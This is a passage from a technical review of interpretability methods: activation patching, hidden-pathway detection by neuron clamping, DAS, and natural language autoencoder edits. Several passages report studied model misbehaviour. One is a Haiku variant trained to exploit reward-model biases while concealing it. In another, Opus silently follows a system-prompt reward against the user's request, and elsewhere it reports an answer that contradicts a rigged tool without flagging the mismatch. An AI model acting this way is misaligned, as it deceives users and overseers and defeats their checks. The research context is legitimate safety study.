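A planted unit takes the input x of a later MLP and outputs max(0, u·x − b), where u is some direction. Liu and Chen set the threshold b slightly above the highest value of u·x on any benchmark prompt. If the highest value is 4 and b is 4.2, the unit outputs 0 on every benchmark prompt, but a patch that raises u·x to 5 makes it output 0.8. Some of the units push the model towards the answer that normally accompanies their direction, so a patch that raises u·x above b moves the model further towards the expected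 answer than it would without the unit.

Three of the four designs use out-of-range pathways, which drive at least one neuron to a value it never has in ordinary runs. The pathway consists of new units in one design, acts through one existing neuron in another, and acts through 64 existing neurons in the third. The fourth design uses in-range pathways, which act through 128 existing neurons and keep each neuron within its natural range, so that only the combination of values is unnatural.

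The researchers can switch the planted units off, so they can label every successful patch exactly. If a patch gives a margin of +3 with the pathway on and −1 with it off, the pathway was necessary for the answer, and the patch is a wrong-mechanism success. If the margin is +3 with the pathway on and +1 with it off, the pathway supplied most of the margin, but the patch would have succeeded without it.

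### Distance at the patched site is a poor test

A test for wrong-mechanism successes gives each patch a score, with higher scores for more suspicious patches. The usual way to grade such a test is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success scores higher than a randomly chosen genuine success. Suppose two wrong-mechanism successes score 5 and 2, and two genuine ones score 3 and 1. The wrong-mechanism score is higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. A perfect test has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

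An obvious candidate for the score is the patched activation's distance from natural activations. Liu and Chen measured its distance to the nearest natural activation and to a flat surface fitted through the 30 nearest (local PCA). They also tried a method from Grant and colleagues, which adds the unnatural part of the patched activation to 32 other prompts and records the largest change in the margin. The table gives the range of AUROCs across models and tasks for successful patches only.

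| Test | Out-of-range pathways | In-range pathways |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to nearest natural activation | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Local PCA distance | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.28–0.82 | 0.30–0.68 |
| Unnatural part added to other prompts | 0.57–0.87 | 0.23–0.59 |
| Clamping later neurons | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| Projecting later activity, then clamping | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

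On the pronoun task, nearest-neighbour and local PCA distance scored between 0.21 and 0.46 for every model and every type of pathway, so wrong-mechanism successes were usually closer to natural activations than genuine ones. Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway lets a small, ordinary-looking change alter the decision, while a genuine success often requires a larger change. Treating small distances as suspicious wouldn't work either, because both distances scored close to 0.5 on the verb task in the Pythia models.

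These distances do better when failed patches are included. The nearest-neighbour distance then identifies patches in which the pathway supplied most of the margin with an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.84. But researchers mostly draw conclusions from successful patches, and the distance is unreliable for those.

### Clamping the later neurons

Liu and Chen's own test looks at what happens after the patch. They call the score Hidden-Pathway Contribution, and compute it in four steps:

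1. Run the model on ordinary prompts and record the range of each later MLP neuron, separately for each answer. Leave out the most extreme 0.1% of values at either end.
2. Patch the activation and record the model's answer and margin.
3. Repeat the patched run, but move every later neuron that is outside its range for that answer to the nearest end of the range. Do this layer by layer, so that each layer receives inputs from neurons that are already clamped.
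4. Divide the margin lost by the typical (median) margin in ordinary runs. If clamping doesn't reduce the margin, the score is 0.

Suppose the typical margin is 4, and a patched model answers "she" with a margin of 3. One later neuron has the value 9, although it stays between 0 and 2 when the model ordinarily answers "she". The clamp sets it to 2. If the margin drops from 3 to −1, the score is 4/4 = 1, and the answer depended on the unusual activity. If the margin drops only to 2.5, the score is 0.5/4, or about 0.13, and the unusual activity hardly affected the answer.

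Liu and Chen also tried a score that measures how unusual the later activity is, without clamping anything. Its AUROC was 0.57 to 0.94 for out-of-range pathways, compared with 0.82 to 1.00 for clamping.

Some of the high scores are less impressive than they look. Pathways made of new units have a natural range of 0, so clamping switches them off, which is almost how the researchers defined the correct label. They therefore describe the out-of-range pathways as sanity checks.

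In-range pathways are harder to detect, and clamping reached an AUROC of only 0.39 to 0.70 on the three larger models. A variant first moves each layer's activity onto a surface fitted through 30 similar natural examples, then clamps the neurons. This raised the AUROC to 0.73 to 0.85 on the Pythia models and on Qwen's verb task. On the pronoun task, it still scored only 0.57 for GPT-2 and 0.48 for Qwen, so no available test reliably finds every kind of hidden pathway.

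Results from a single configuration are also noisy. Repeating one configuration on a different graphics processor changed some AUROCs by up to 0.21 and reduced the number of wrong-mechanism successes from 246 to 66.

### Searching for an edit also finds hidden pathways

DAS searches for a direction that makes patches succeed, so it can find a planted pathway if that is easier to use than the model's own mechanism. On the pronoun task, when DAS was trained on a model with out-of-range pathways, those pathways supplied most of the margin in 81% to 100% of its successes. On the verb task, this share was at most 7% in GPT-2, but 46% to 47% in Pythia-6.9B and 47% to 76% in Qwen.

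An edit's strength matters as well as its direction. The researchers also trained DAS on the unmodified models, then applied its edits at 0.2 to 4 times their normal strength with the pathways present. Out-of-range pathways still dominated 31% to 77% of the successes on the pronoun task.

An SAE user who tries hundreds of features at several strengths and reports the ones that flip the answer is running a similar but less powerful search. A high success rate on the prompts used for that search is then weak evidence about the natural mechanism.

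Liu and Chen found that penalising DAS for unnatural activity in later layers partly solves the problem in GPT-2. On the pronoun task, the share of successes that depended mostly on out-of-range pathways fell from nearly all to under 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. The penalty was much less effective when they barred DAS from the directions that carry the genuine signal. DAS then succeeded less often, but at least 92% of its remaining successes still relied mostly on out-of-range pathways.

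### Unmodified models and learned reconstructions

Liu and Chen's low rates for unmodified models are weak evidence that hidden pathways are rare, because clamping misses most in-range pathways. In Pythia-6.9B, clamping flagged only about 0.3% of the wrong-mechanism successes that in-range pathways produced on the pronoun task. It flagged none of the 2,232 restricted DAS successes in the unmodified Pythia, but at that rate we would expect it to flag only three even if 1,000 of them had used such pathways.

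In Qwen2.5-7B, where clamping flagged about 30% of restricted DAS successes on the verb task, it also flagged 12% to 14% on the pronoun task. All of these came from patches at the last token in layer 20. They pushed normally active neurons outside their ranges instead of activating dormant ones. These patches were unusually far from natural activations, unlike most wrong-mechanism successes in the benchmark. Their local PCA distance was 2.5 to 7 times that of whole-activation copies in the same place. Liu and Chen call the flagged successes candidates, because nobody knows the true mechanism and clamping can exaggerate a neuron's importance if later layers react to the clamp.

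The study tested activation swaps, mean differences and DAS, so its percentages don't give error rates for SAE or NLA reconstructions. An NLA edit, for example, may change many parts of the activation at once.

Clamping should also work for patched reconstructions. In the Sacramento experiment, a researcher could record the range of each neuron's activation on many prompts that Haiku ordinarily answers with "Sacramento", then clamp the patched Dallas run to those ranges. But Liu and Chen clamp only MLP neurons at the final position, so their test could miss a pathway through attention or another position. Open-ended text also has no small set of answers for which to record the ranges.

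### Flagging patches by Mahalanobis distance

*reward-lens*, a software library released in April 2026, relies on distance at the patched site. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, describes it as a toolkit for reward models, which score a language model's responses during training. The library fits a mean μ and covariance matrix Σ to ordinary activations of each component. It then computes the Mahalanobis distance of a patched activation a,

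D = √((a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ)),

which measures distance in standard deviations and allows for correlations between coordinates. The library flags a patch if D is greater than 2. It labels a flagged patch "harmless" if the patch changes the reward by less than 10% of the original difference between the two responses, and "pernicious" otherwise.

The threshold of 2 looks much too low. If a vector has d independent coordinates, each one standard deviation from its mean, its distance D is √d, which is 64 for the 4,096-dimensional activations of the models Nadaf tested. Unless the software rescales the distance, a threshold of 2 would flag nearly every natural activation.

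A better threshold wouldn't fix the labels. A patch that changes the reward through the model's own mechanism should have a large effect, and if it were also far from the mean, it would be labeled pernicious under this rule. Conversely, a patch with a small effect on the tested prompt may have a large one in another context. The flag is a good reason to inspect a patch, but it doesn't establish whether the mechanism is natural or an artifact. In Liu and Chen's benchmark, Mahalanobis distance performed anywhere from worse than guessing to fairly well, depending on the model and task.

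### Training interventions to stay close to natural activations

Grant and colleagues reduce the distance by adding a counterfactual latent loss to DAS. Suppose a patch should produce an activation that represents "California" and "capital". They take natural activations that have both properties according to the hypothesis, average them to get a target h_CL, and penalise the patched activation ĥ for differing from it:

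½‖ĥ − h_CL‖² − ½ cos(ĥ, h_CL).

In a Llama-based model, small weights on this loss brought the patched activations closer to the natural distribution without reducing DAS's accuracy. In an artificial task with ten classes, a version of the loss applied only to the relevant subspaces cut the earth mover's distance from 0.032 to 0.007. It also worked better on classes DAS had not trained on.

Grant and colleagues acknowledge that the loss doesn't distinguish harmful departures from harmless ones. The average can also be a bad target. In their four-dimensional network, the average class-A activation isn't in class A, so an edit that matched it perfectly would fail. The target also depends on the researcher's hypothesis about which activations share a variable, and the experiment is often supposed to test that hypothesis.

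### Moving an edit back onto natural activations

Another option is to correct the activation after the edit. Projecting it onto the convex hull of natural activations can produce a mixture that never occurs in the network, so a more careful method follows the shape of the natural activations.

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What is four days after Monday?" They averaged the model's activations for each answer and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. The curve forms a loop from Monday to Sunday. They then moved an activation from one day to another, either in a straight line or along the curve.

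Both routes had the same endpoints. Along the curve, the model's answer passed through the intermediate days in order. Along the straight line, probability jumped between days that aren't neighbours, and sometimes went mostly to unrelated words. Averaged over four tasks, outputs along the straight line were about 2.8 times as far from the model's natural outputs as those along the curve.

Wurgaft and colleagues also searched for activations that would produce natural sequences of outputs. The resulting paths followed the activation curve more closely than straight lines did, but the R² was only 0.75 to 0.78 on three tasks and 0.47 on a task about people's ages. So a natural-looking output can come from an activation some distance from the natural curve. The method also requires a concept with a known structure, such as days or ages. It isn't obvious what curve would connect concepts like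 Texas and California.

A diffusion model of activations doesn't require choosing a curve. Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, trained such models on one billion residual stream activations. During training, they mixed a natural activation h with random noise ε to get (1 − t)h + tε, and a network learned to predict ε − h from the mixture and the noise level t. To correct an edited activation, they mixed it with noise in equal parts and used the trained network to remove the noise in 20 steps.

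For example, suppose the edited value of one coordinate is 3 and the noise is −1, so the mixture is 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × (−1) = 1. The network receives only the 1. If a clean value of 2 is more typical than 3 among natural activations that give this mixture, the network will move the coordinate towards 2. More noise allows a larger correction but erases more of the original activation, possibly including the edit.

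For Llama 8B, the diffusion model raised the loss by 0.05 when it rebuilt activations from half-noised copies, while an SAE raised it by 0.20. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the diffusion model receives a noisy version of the whole activation, while the SAE has to compress the activation into a few features. When Luo and colleagues applied the correction to edits of 500 SAE features, the text was more fluent at the same strength of the intended concept. They conclude that unnatural activations cause some of the failures of SAE steering.

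This doesn't make it a test of mechanism. The model treats each token and layer separately, without information about the prompt, so its correction may be natural in general but wrong for this context. The correction can also change features that the researcher wanted to hold fixed. It may leave hidden pathways active if they respond to activations that look natural at the patched site, as many did in Liu and Chen's benchmark.

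Hinjos and Urcelay (2026), in *Generative Latent Priors for Interpreting and Steering Protein Language Models*, tested the method on models of protein sequences. The correction made properties such as charge easier to steer, but it also shifted them when the steering strength was zero. It made activations more natural at first, but the activations of the completed sequences were no more natural with the correction than without it. They attribute this to the repeated rewriting of the sequence, not to the diffusion model.

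### Controls for an edited reconstruction

Since no single test settles the mechanism, researchers need several controls. Each can detect some failures but not others.

| Control | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Insert the unedited reconstruction | Damage from deleting the reconstruction error | A pathway that only the edit activates |
| Set the feature in several ways | An effect that depends on how the feature is set | A fault common to all the methods |
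| Vary the dose | An effect that appears only outside the feature's natural range | A hidden pathway that is active within that range |
| Patch unrelated features | General disruption | A side effect specific to the tested feature |
| Test new contexts | Dormant changes and results limited to a few prompts | Changes in untested contexts |
| Repeat on a randomly initialised network | Success that doesn't require a trained network | Artifacts specific to the trained network |

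The unedited reconstruction is the right baseline for an edit that drops the reconstruction error, and the ordinary run is the right baseline for an edit that preserves it. Adding matched noise shows whether the reconstruction does unusually large damage. If the procedure includes a diffusion correction, the researcher should run that correction without an edit, since Hinjos and Urcelay found that it has effects of its own.

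They also compared steering in opposite directions, which removes some artifacts. Suppose steering a property up raises it by 5, and steering it down also raises it by 1 instead of lowering it. If the true effects are equal and opposite and the artifact adds the same amount to both, the artifact is (5 + 1)/2 = 3 and the true effect is (5 − 1)/2 = 2. This calculation fails if the artifact depends on direction, which is likely for an SAE feature because turning it up may be natural, but pushing it below zero never is.

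A researcher can test whether an intervention is well defined by setting the feature in several ways and checking whether the results agree. One way is to retrain the SAE and repeat the edit with the matching feature, but there may not be one. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs with 131,000 features on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, changing only the random seed, and found that only 30% of the features were shared. Another way is to take the feature's new values from several natural prompts, as with Oakland and San Diego. Agreement isn't conclusive, because SAEs trained on similar data may all miss the same content.

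Graded doses are most informative when the researcher knows the feature's natural range, because they can then show whether the output changes only outside that range. A sudden jump in the output isn't by itself evidence of an artifact, since networks also have thresholds in their ordinary computation. Smaller doses aren't always safer, as Grant and colleagues' four-dimensional network showed.

*Why Steering Works* (2026) assumes that, on average, larger doses push activations further from the natural ones and do more damage. This is plausible for large edits, but the weekday experiment shows how it can fail when an edit moves between two natural activations. If natural activations form a circle and the edit moves straight across it, the half dose puts the activation at the centre, the point on the path furthest from the circle, and the full dose returns it to the circle. A dose-response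 curve can therefore look strange at intermediate doses even when the full edit produces a natural activation.

*From Approximation to Emergence* recommends patching unrelated model states as a control. In the Dallas experiment, one could edit features for a colour or a sport at the same position and with the same change in length. If these edits also produce "Sacramento", the California edit isn't specific. If they don't, general disruption probably doesn't explain the California edit's effect, but the California feature direction may still activate a hidden pathway.

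Testing in new contexts is the only direct way to find dormant changes, and the number of tests needed depends on how rarely the changes appear. If a patch misbehaves in a quarter of contexts, ten random tests will miss the problem about 6% of the time (0.75¹⁰). If it misbehaves in 1% of contexts, even 100 tests will miss it about 37% of the time. Choosing contexts where the claim is most likely to fail is more efficient than sampling at random. For example, the California edit should give Sacramento when the prompt asks for a capital, but not when it asks for a governor.

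Running the same analysis on a randomly initialised network tests whether its results depend on training. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights, in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. Another language model wrote a description of each feature and then used it to predict which tokens activated the feature. In many settings, especially with the larger models, these predictions were about as accurate for the random networks as for the trained ones. Measures of reconstruction quality were often similar too.

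Features in the later layers of trained models responded to a wider variety of tokens, while those in random networks mostly stayed tied to one or a few. A random network passes on much of the structure in its input text, so an SAE can find readable features there even though the network has learned no concepts. Heap and colleagues show that a readable label and a good reconstruction do not establish that a feature belongs to a learned computation, and they recommend random networks as a routine baseline.

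This control is more useful for methods that search for an edit, such as DAS, than for judging a particular patch. A random network doesn't answer "Austin" to begin with, so we would expect a California edit to fail to produce "Sacramento" there. But if a search can find an edit that gives the desired answers in a random network, finding one in the trained network is poor evidence of a learned mechanism.

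## Patching activations rebuilt from text

Edits to the text of an NLA combine most of the difficulties described so far. The reconstruction explains only 60% to 80% of the variance in activations, so its typical error is 45% to 63% of an activation's typical distance from the mean. The reconstructor is a language model, so a researcher who changes one word can't easily tell what else changes in the vector. Different phrasings of the same edit also give different vectors. Even so, these edits sometimes change a model's output in the way a reader of the new text would expect.

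### From "rabbit" to "mouse"

Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans its rhymes. At the end of a couplet's first line, it already represents words that could end the second. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for the same planning in Claude Opus 4.6. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," Opus continues with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit." The NLA's description of the activation at the newline between the two lines repeatedly mentions a rabbit.

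The researchers rewrote that description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" throughout. They then made an error-preserving edit at the newline, adding the difference between the two reconstructions, Δ = R′(h) − R(h), scaled to a fraction α of the activation's length:

h ← h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖.

Once α reached 0.5, Opus stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit". "Mouse" and "house" became the most common endings and appeared about equally often. One edited couplet ended "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". But fewer than 80% of the completions ended in one of those words, and some were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues put the success rate at roughly 50%.

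They also tried direct patching, which replaces the activation with the edited reconstruction, rescaled to the original length. This leaves out the reconstruction error. Direct patching didn't change Opus 4.6's behaviour, but it consistently made Haiku 3.5 produce "mouse" when they used an NLA trained at the layer where Lindsey and colleagues had located the planning.

Direct patching may have failed on Opus because it dropped the reconstruction error or because its edit was too small to change the rhyme. Steering, which partly worked, kept the error but also changed the size of the edit. Suppose the original and edited reconstructions both have length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.95. Their difference, Δ, then has length √(2 − 2 × 0.95), or about 0.32. Steering at α = 0.5 stretches Δ to length 0.5, about 1.6 times its original length. If the cosine is 0.99, Δ is only 0.14 long and steering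 multiplies it by about 3.5. Direct patching leaves Δ at its original length. Adding Δ without rescaling it would show whether the edit's size or the missing error was responsible.

### Wrong layer, several tokens or a poor reconstruction

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues offer three possible reasons why steering only partly succeeded, and think direct patching may have failed for similar reasons. The plan may matter most at another layer, it may be spread over several tokens, or the reconstructor may have rebuilt it badly.

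The layer matters because later tokens can attend to the newline position at every layer. The paper's main Opus NLA works about two-thirds of the way through the model. If the second line picks up "rabbit" from earlier layers, a patch at that depth comes too late. The Haiku result supports this explanation, but the model and the NLA differed as well as the layer. A cleaner test would repeat the Haiku patch with an NLA deliberately trained at the wrong layer.

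Results from a version of Haiku 3.5 also suggest that the layer affects what an NLA detects. Anthropic had trained this model to exploit known biases in reward models while hiding that it was doing so. Descriptions from an NLA just before the model's midpoint mentioned reward-model bias. Those from NLAs two-thirds of the way through mentioned some of the individual biases but not the general idea.

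If the plan is spread over several tokens, replacing the newline's activation leaves copies of "rabbit" elsewhere. Patching several positions together would test this.

A poor reconstruction should harm direct patching more than steering. Steering uses the difference between the original and edited reconstructions, so any error they share cancels, whereas direct patching puts that error into the network. When one description fits several activations, training on squared error pushes the reconstruction toward their average. For example, if "a couplet about an animal" fits both (1, 0) and (0, 1), the average is (0.5, 0.5), which the network might never produce. Rescaling corrects the length of this vector but not its direction. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Chen, 2026) proposes an NLA that models the whole distribution of activations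 compatible with a text. Chen uses it to train better verbalizers, but one could also patch in an activation sampled from this distribution instead of the average.

An ordinary activation patch could show whether the reconstruction or the location was at fault. This test would copy the newline activation from a couplet that Opus naturally ends with "mouse" into the carrot couplet at the same layer. If Opus then writes "mouse", the reconstruction was at fault. If it still writes "rabbit", even a perfect reconstruction would probably have failed at that location.

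### What a null result shows

An activation can matter even when patching it has no effect. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, explains why with a standard example from philosophy. Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, and both rocks hit it at the same moment. Either rock alone would have broken the bottle, so it still breaks if we take one away. Because of this overdetermination, if we tested by removing one cause at a time, we would wrongly conclude that neither rock mattered.

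Suppose a network's preference for "rabbit" is min(10, 10a + 10b), where a is the plan at the newline and b is a direct association with "carrot". When both equal 1, the preference is 10. Setting either one to 0 leaves it at 10, and setting both to 0 reduces it to 0.

In pre-emption, which is slightly different, Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks the bottle, but Billy's would have broken it a moment later. The network equivalent is a backup b that becomes active only when the main component a fails, for example b = 1 − a. Mueller expects single removals to find the main component and miss the backup. That is right if the backup compensates only partly, but in this example it compensates fully, so removing the main component has no visible effect either.

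Pre-emption is the more likely problem here. Mueller cites backup attention heads as known cases of it, but notes that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. When several components support the same output, their effects usually add up, so removing one of them measurably changes the output.

The direct patch on Opus was also meant to replace "rabbit" with "mouse", not just remove it. A backup could therefore explain the null result only if it was strong enough to outweigh whatever "mouse" content the patch carried. Mueller recommends testing a component both ways, by switching it off where it is active and on where it is inactive. The equivalent here would be to insert the "mouse" reconstruction into a couplet that doesn't favour any particular animal. If Opus then writes "mouse", the vector works, and something else in the carrot prompt was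 keeping "rabbit" in place.

A patch can also affect later steps without changing the final answer. In another of Mueller's examples, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who survives by ducking. The boulder caused the hiker to duck, but the hiker would also have survived without the boulder. Similarly, the "mouse" patch might have changed Opus's later activations, or raised the probability of "mouse" from 0.01% to 5%, without changing the words Opus wrote. Measuring those activations and that probability would make the null result much more informative.

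### From reward to penalty

The rhyme edit put the word "mouse" into the description, so the patch might have just made Opus more likely to write "mouse" anywhere. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore tried an edit that didn't name the new answer. Their system prompt contained a reward function that assigned a reward of 0.2 to even numbers, and the user then asked for a random odd integer. Opus always gave an odd number without the system prompt, but with it almost always gave an even one, such as 42, and never mentioned the reward.

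The researchers took the NLA's descriptions of the final ">" of the reward function's closing tag and changed "reward" to "penalty". They averaged the resulting difference between the rebuilt activations over five sampled descriptions, added it at that token, and repeated the procedure ten times. Opus gave odd numbers more often than with a random vector, and every answer was still a number. They take this as evidence that the description captured a belief Opus held before it chose a number.

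But an odd number is also what the user asked for, and what Opus gives when there is no reward. A patch that only erased the information about the reward would have the same effect as one that turned the reward into a penalty. The random vector isn't a good control because it is unlikely to erase anything so specific. A better control would change "reward" to something irrelevant, such as "colour". An even more convincing test would start from a prompt that penalises even numbers, edit "penalty" to "reward", and check whether Opus now goes against the user's request.

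Šekrst and Geld also prefer a weaker reading. The difference vector carries the content of the edit, so Opus may respond to it much as it would to a prompt stating that even numbers are penalised. They think the experiment shows that the edited state is causally connected to the choice of number, but not whether that state is a belief, a representation of the instructions or a disposition towards certain outputs.

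The behaviour is also fragile. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the choice between odd and even depends on small details of the prompt, including the size of the reward, and on numerical details of how the model runs. The experiment doesn't seem to replicate on Anthropic's public API. If the model is that close to switching, a fairly weak intervention could change its answer, so the switch is poor evidence of how much the answer normally depends on the reward.

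### Editing predictions about reasoning

In a later experiment with better controls, Vitenko (2026), in *VERS*, trained an NLA on Qwen3-1.7B, a small model that reasons in writing before it answers. The model often stops to check its work in a paragraph that begins "Wait" or "Hmm". The last paragraph of an NLA description predicts what text comes next, and Vitenko replaced it with one of two fixed sentences. The "doubt" edit predicted a double-check, and the "continue" edit predicted the next step of the solution. Vitenko added the resulting difference in the reconstruction once, scaled to a quarter of the activation's length, and let the model write 60 more tokens.

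The table shows how often the next paragraph began by expressing doubt at 200 places where the model had originally carried on and 200 where it had written "Wait".

| Place | No added vector | Doubt edit | Continue edit | Random vector of the same length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where the model had carried on | 8.8% | 35.1% | 6.5% | 6.5% |
| Where it had written "Wait" | 96.5% | 96.7% | 74.2% | 94.1% |

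Each edit had the effect expected from its text, and the random vector had little effect. The edits worked even though the NLA explained only 30% of the variance on reasoning text, compared with 63% on web pages and chats. An edit that keeps the reconstruction error can therefore succeed with a very poor reconstruction, so poor reconstruction is a less convincing explanation for the failures of steering on Opus. But at larger strengths, even the control edits suppressed doubt, so a strong continue edit would have looked successful regardless of its text.

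Vitenko then averaged the continue edit over 35 places in one solution and added the result at paragraph breaks, this time scaled to the full length of the activation. On GSM8K, a test of school-level maths problems, this shortened the model's output by 45.8% and lowered its accuracy by 0.82 percentage points. Adding random directions didn't shorten the output.

Reduced doubt doesn't fully explain the shorter reasoning. Vitenko built a second direction without the NLA, from the average difference between real activations before "Wait" and before ordinary paragraphs. In a separate test on 150 questions, both directions removed about 90% of the paragraphs that expressed doubt, but the NLA direction cut the median reasoning length by 55% and the other direction by only 27%. The text edit must have changed something else that affects length, so it is a fat-handed intervention on doubt. On hard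 competition problems, it also made the model switch into Chinese in 37% of its attempts.

The doubt edit worked less well when Vitenko averaged it over the same 35 places. It did not clearly increase the number of doubting paragraphs at any of the three strengths tested. Reversing the continue direction did, raising the number from 28.7 per answer to 53.2 at the lowest strength. The two directions were almost perpendicular, with a cosine of 0.022, even though "stop and check" and "carry on" sound like opposites in English. Vitenko suggests that the doubt edit added little because all 35 places came just before the model expressed doubt anyway.

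The wording of an edit also affects the vector. Five paraphrases of the continue sentence gave directions with an average cosine of 0.754, or an angle of about 41 degrees. Directions built from different solutions with the same wording had cosines of at least 0.93. The instruction "Make the description predict the next step" therefore has several versions, and it is ill-defined if those versions also differ in their effects on the model.

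Vitenko points out that nobody has tested whether the verbalizer's text is needed. The reconstructor might produce a similar direction from two hand-written sentences about checking and continuing. The same doubt applies to the rhyme experiment, since the reconstructor can turn any text about a mouse into a vector. The patch shows that Opus responds to that vector, but it is evidence about the verbalizer only if the original description of the rabbit contributed something a generic text would not. Researchers could check this by making the same edit to a description of an unrelated poem.

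The verbalizer also needs a test in the other direction, from activation to text. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes one that adds a vector for a known concept to every position in a Qwen model and checks whether the NLA's descriptions mention that concept. The added vector is as long as a typical activation, so the signal is very strong, and the descriptions might not mention subtler changes.

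### Identifying an activation without describing its role

Šekrst and Geld argue that a good reconstruction shows only that a text identifies an activation, not that it correctly describes what the activation does. They imagine a description that says an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the part about vocabulary to find the right vector. The part about softening bad news could then be missing or false without making the reconstruction worse.

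The same problem arises in the Dallas example. "The state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both refer to Texas, but only the first phrase hints at how the model gets from Dallas to Austin. If a reconstructor recovered only the Texas content, both phrases would get the same score.

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, ran a similar test on a released NLA. The test passed two texts through the reconstructor and checked which gave a vector closer to the real activation. The activation's own description gave the closer vector in all 320 comparisons with descriptions of other conversations, but only 60.2% of the time against a copy with one claim made false. With 35 conversations and a standard error of 6.7 points, the second result is hard to distinguish from guessing. The test also counts the verbalizer's own description as true, although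 such descriptions contain errors. It covers only claims about the conversation, so it doesn't show how well the reconstructor would do on claims about the model's reasoning.

In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) altered claims one at a time in the descriptions of a Qwen2.5-7B NLA. Only about 2% of 1,517 claims had a noticeable effect on the reconstruction. This is a lower bound, since the test often missed content that the activation did contain. Paraphrasing the whole description did little harm to the reconstruction, but hiding its content words ruined it. The reconstruction score therefore seems to depend mostly on the general subject.

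Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting true claims harms the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, though the trend was noisy. Deleting false claims related to the text also did more harm than deleting unrelated ones. Šekrst and Geld reply that a claim's closeness to the subject would explain both results without any sensitivity to truth, because true claims tend to be the closest.

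In the rhyme and reward edits, changing a few words changed both the vector and the model's behaviour. Šekrst and Geld accept that the words moved the reconstruction, but note that steering the model tested what the state does, while the reconstruction score did not. They suggest a routine check in which a researcher edits the part of a description that states the activation's role and rebuilds the vector from both versions. If the vector doesn't change, the reconstruction score doesn't support that part of the description. If it does change, the researcher steers with the difference between the two vectors and compares the model's behaviour with what the description predicts.

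This procedure is sensible, but rescaling could make its results misleading. If an edit moves the reconstruction by only 1% of the activation's length, steering at α = 0.5 magnifies the change 50 times, along with any accidental effects of the wording. Researchers should report the difference's length before rescaling. They should also make the same kind of edit to statements known to be false. If those edits steer the model just as well, successful steering is not evidence that a description was true.

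### NLAs that start from false statements

NLA training begins with summaries written by Claude. *How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests how much these summaries matter by training two NLAs on Qwen2.5-7B, one from the usual summaries and one from summaries in which Claude was told to make every statement false. After the full training, the normal NLA explained 70% of the variance and the one that started from false summaries explained 68%, even though 99.3% of its statements were wrong about the text the model was reading.

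The contrast is smaller than it sounds, because 92.4% of the normal NLA's statements were also implausible. Both did much worse than Anthropic's NLA for Opus 4.6, which had reported accuracies of 64% on themes and 24% on details. But the Opus NLA explained only 61% of the variance, so better reconstruction doesn't guarantee more accurate text.

The false descriptions still contained useful clues. Even when told to write falsehoods, Claude usually quoted the last word of the passage correctly, and many of the false details were on a related subject. An NLA trained only on the last paragraph of each summary, which deals with the final token, reached 67%. Vitenko edited that same paragraph, so those edits may have changed the part of the description that most affects the reconstruction.

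The verbalizer and reconstructor may also develop a private code, in which false wording reliably stands for something else. Dingeto found such codes in small artificial tests, where a reconstructor trained separately from the verbalizer largely ignored the coded wording but still responded to true claims. Released NLAs show little sign of such a code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that paraphrasing a description or translating it into French reduced accuracy only slightly, and Denamganaï also found only a small loss from rewording. The safest check for a patch is to rebuild both texts with a separately trained reconstructor and see whether the edit still works.

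### Themes and corroboration

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who developed NLAs, don't treat a good reconstruction as proof that a description is true. They present the rhyme experiment as evidence that descriptions have some causal connection to the output, as SAE features sometimes do, rather than as a better way to steer. They recommend reading descriptions for themes rather than individual claims, and giving more weight to claims that recur at several tokens. Anthropic's public announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), gives similar advice and adds that its researchers try to confirm findings by independent methods before fully trusting them.

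For example, in one of their case studies, Opus 4.6 had to do a sum with a code tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of 491. It reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The NLA's descriptions suggested that Opus had worked out the answer beforehand and used that answer. An attribution graph, which doesn't depend on the NLA's text, showed features for "ends with 91" before the tool call and stronger attention to the model's own answer than to the tool's.

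Šekrst and Geld object that such checks are least available where people most want to use NLAs. For example, researchers cannot directly observe a model's unspoken suspicion that it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made test prompts more realistic and found that the NLA's descriptions mentioned testing less often or equally often. They also steered the model towards and away from awareness of testing, and the descriptions changed as expected. But a state that only tracked how artificial a prompt looks could respond in the same way. These checks support the claim that Opus represents some difference between tests and ordinary use, but it remains a hypothesis that this state is a belief about being tested.

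## Whether a successful edit identifies a variable the model uses

Suppose the California edit passes every control. It changes only the state, no hidden pathway becomes active, and Haiku answers Sacramento. The argument from there to a mechanism claim has three premises:

- The edit changed only this feature.
- The output changed as the hypothesis predicted.
- No other variable would have predicted the same change.

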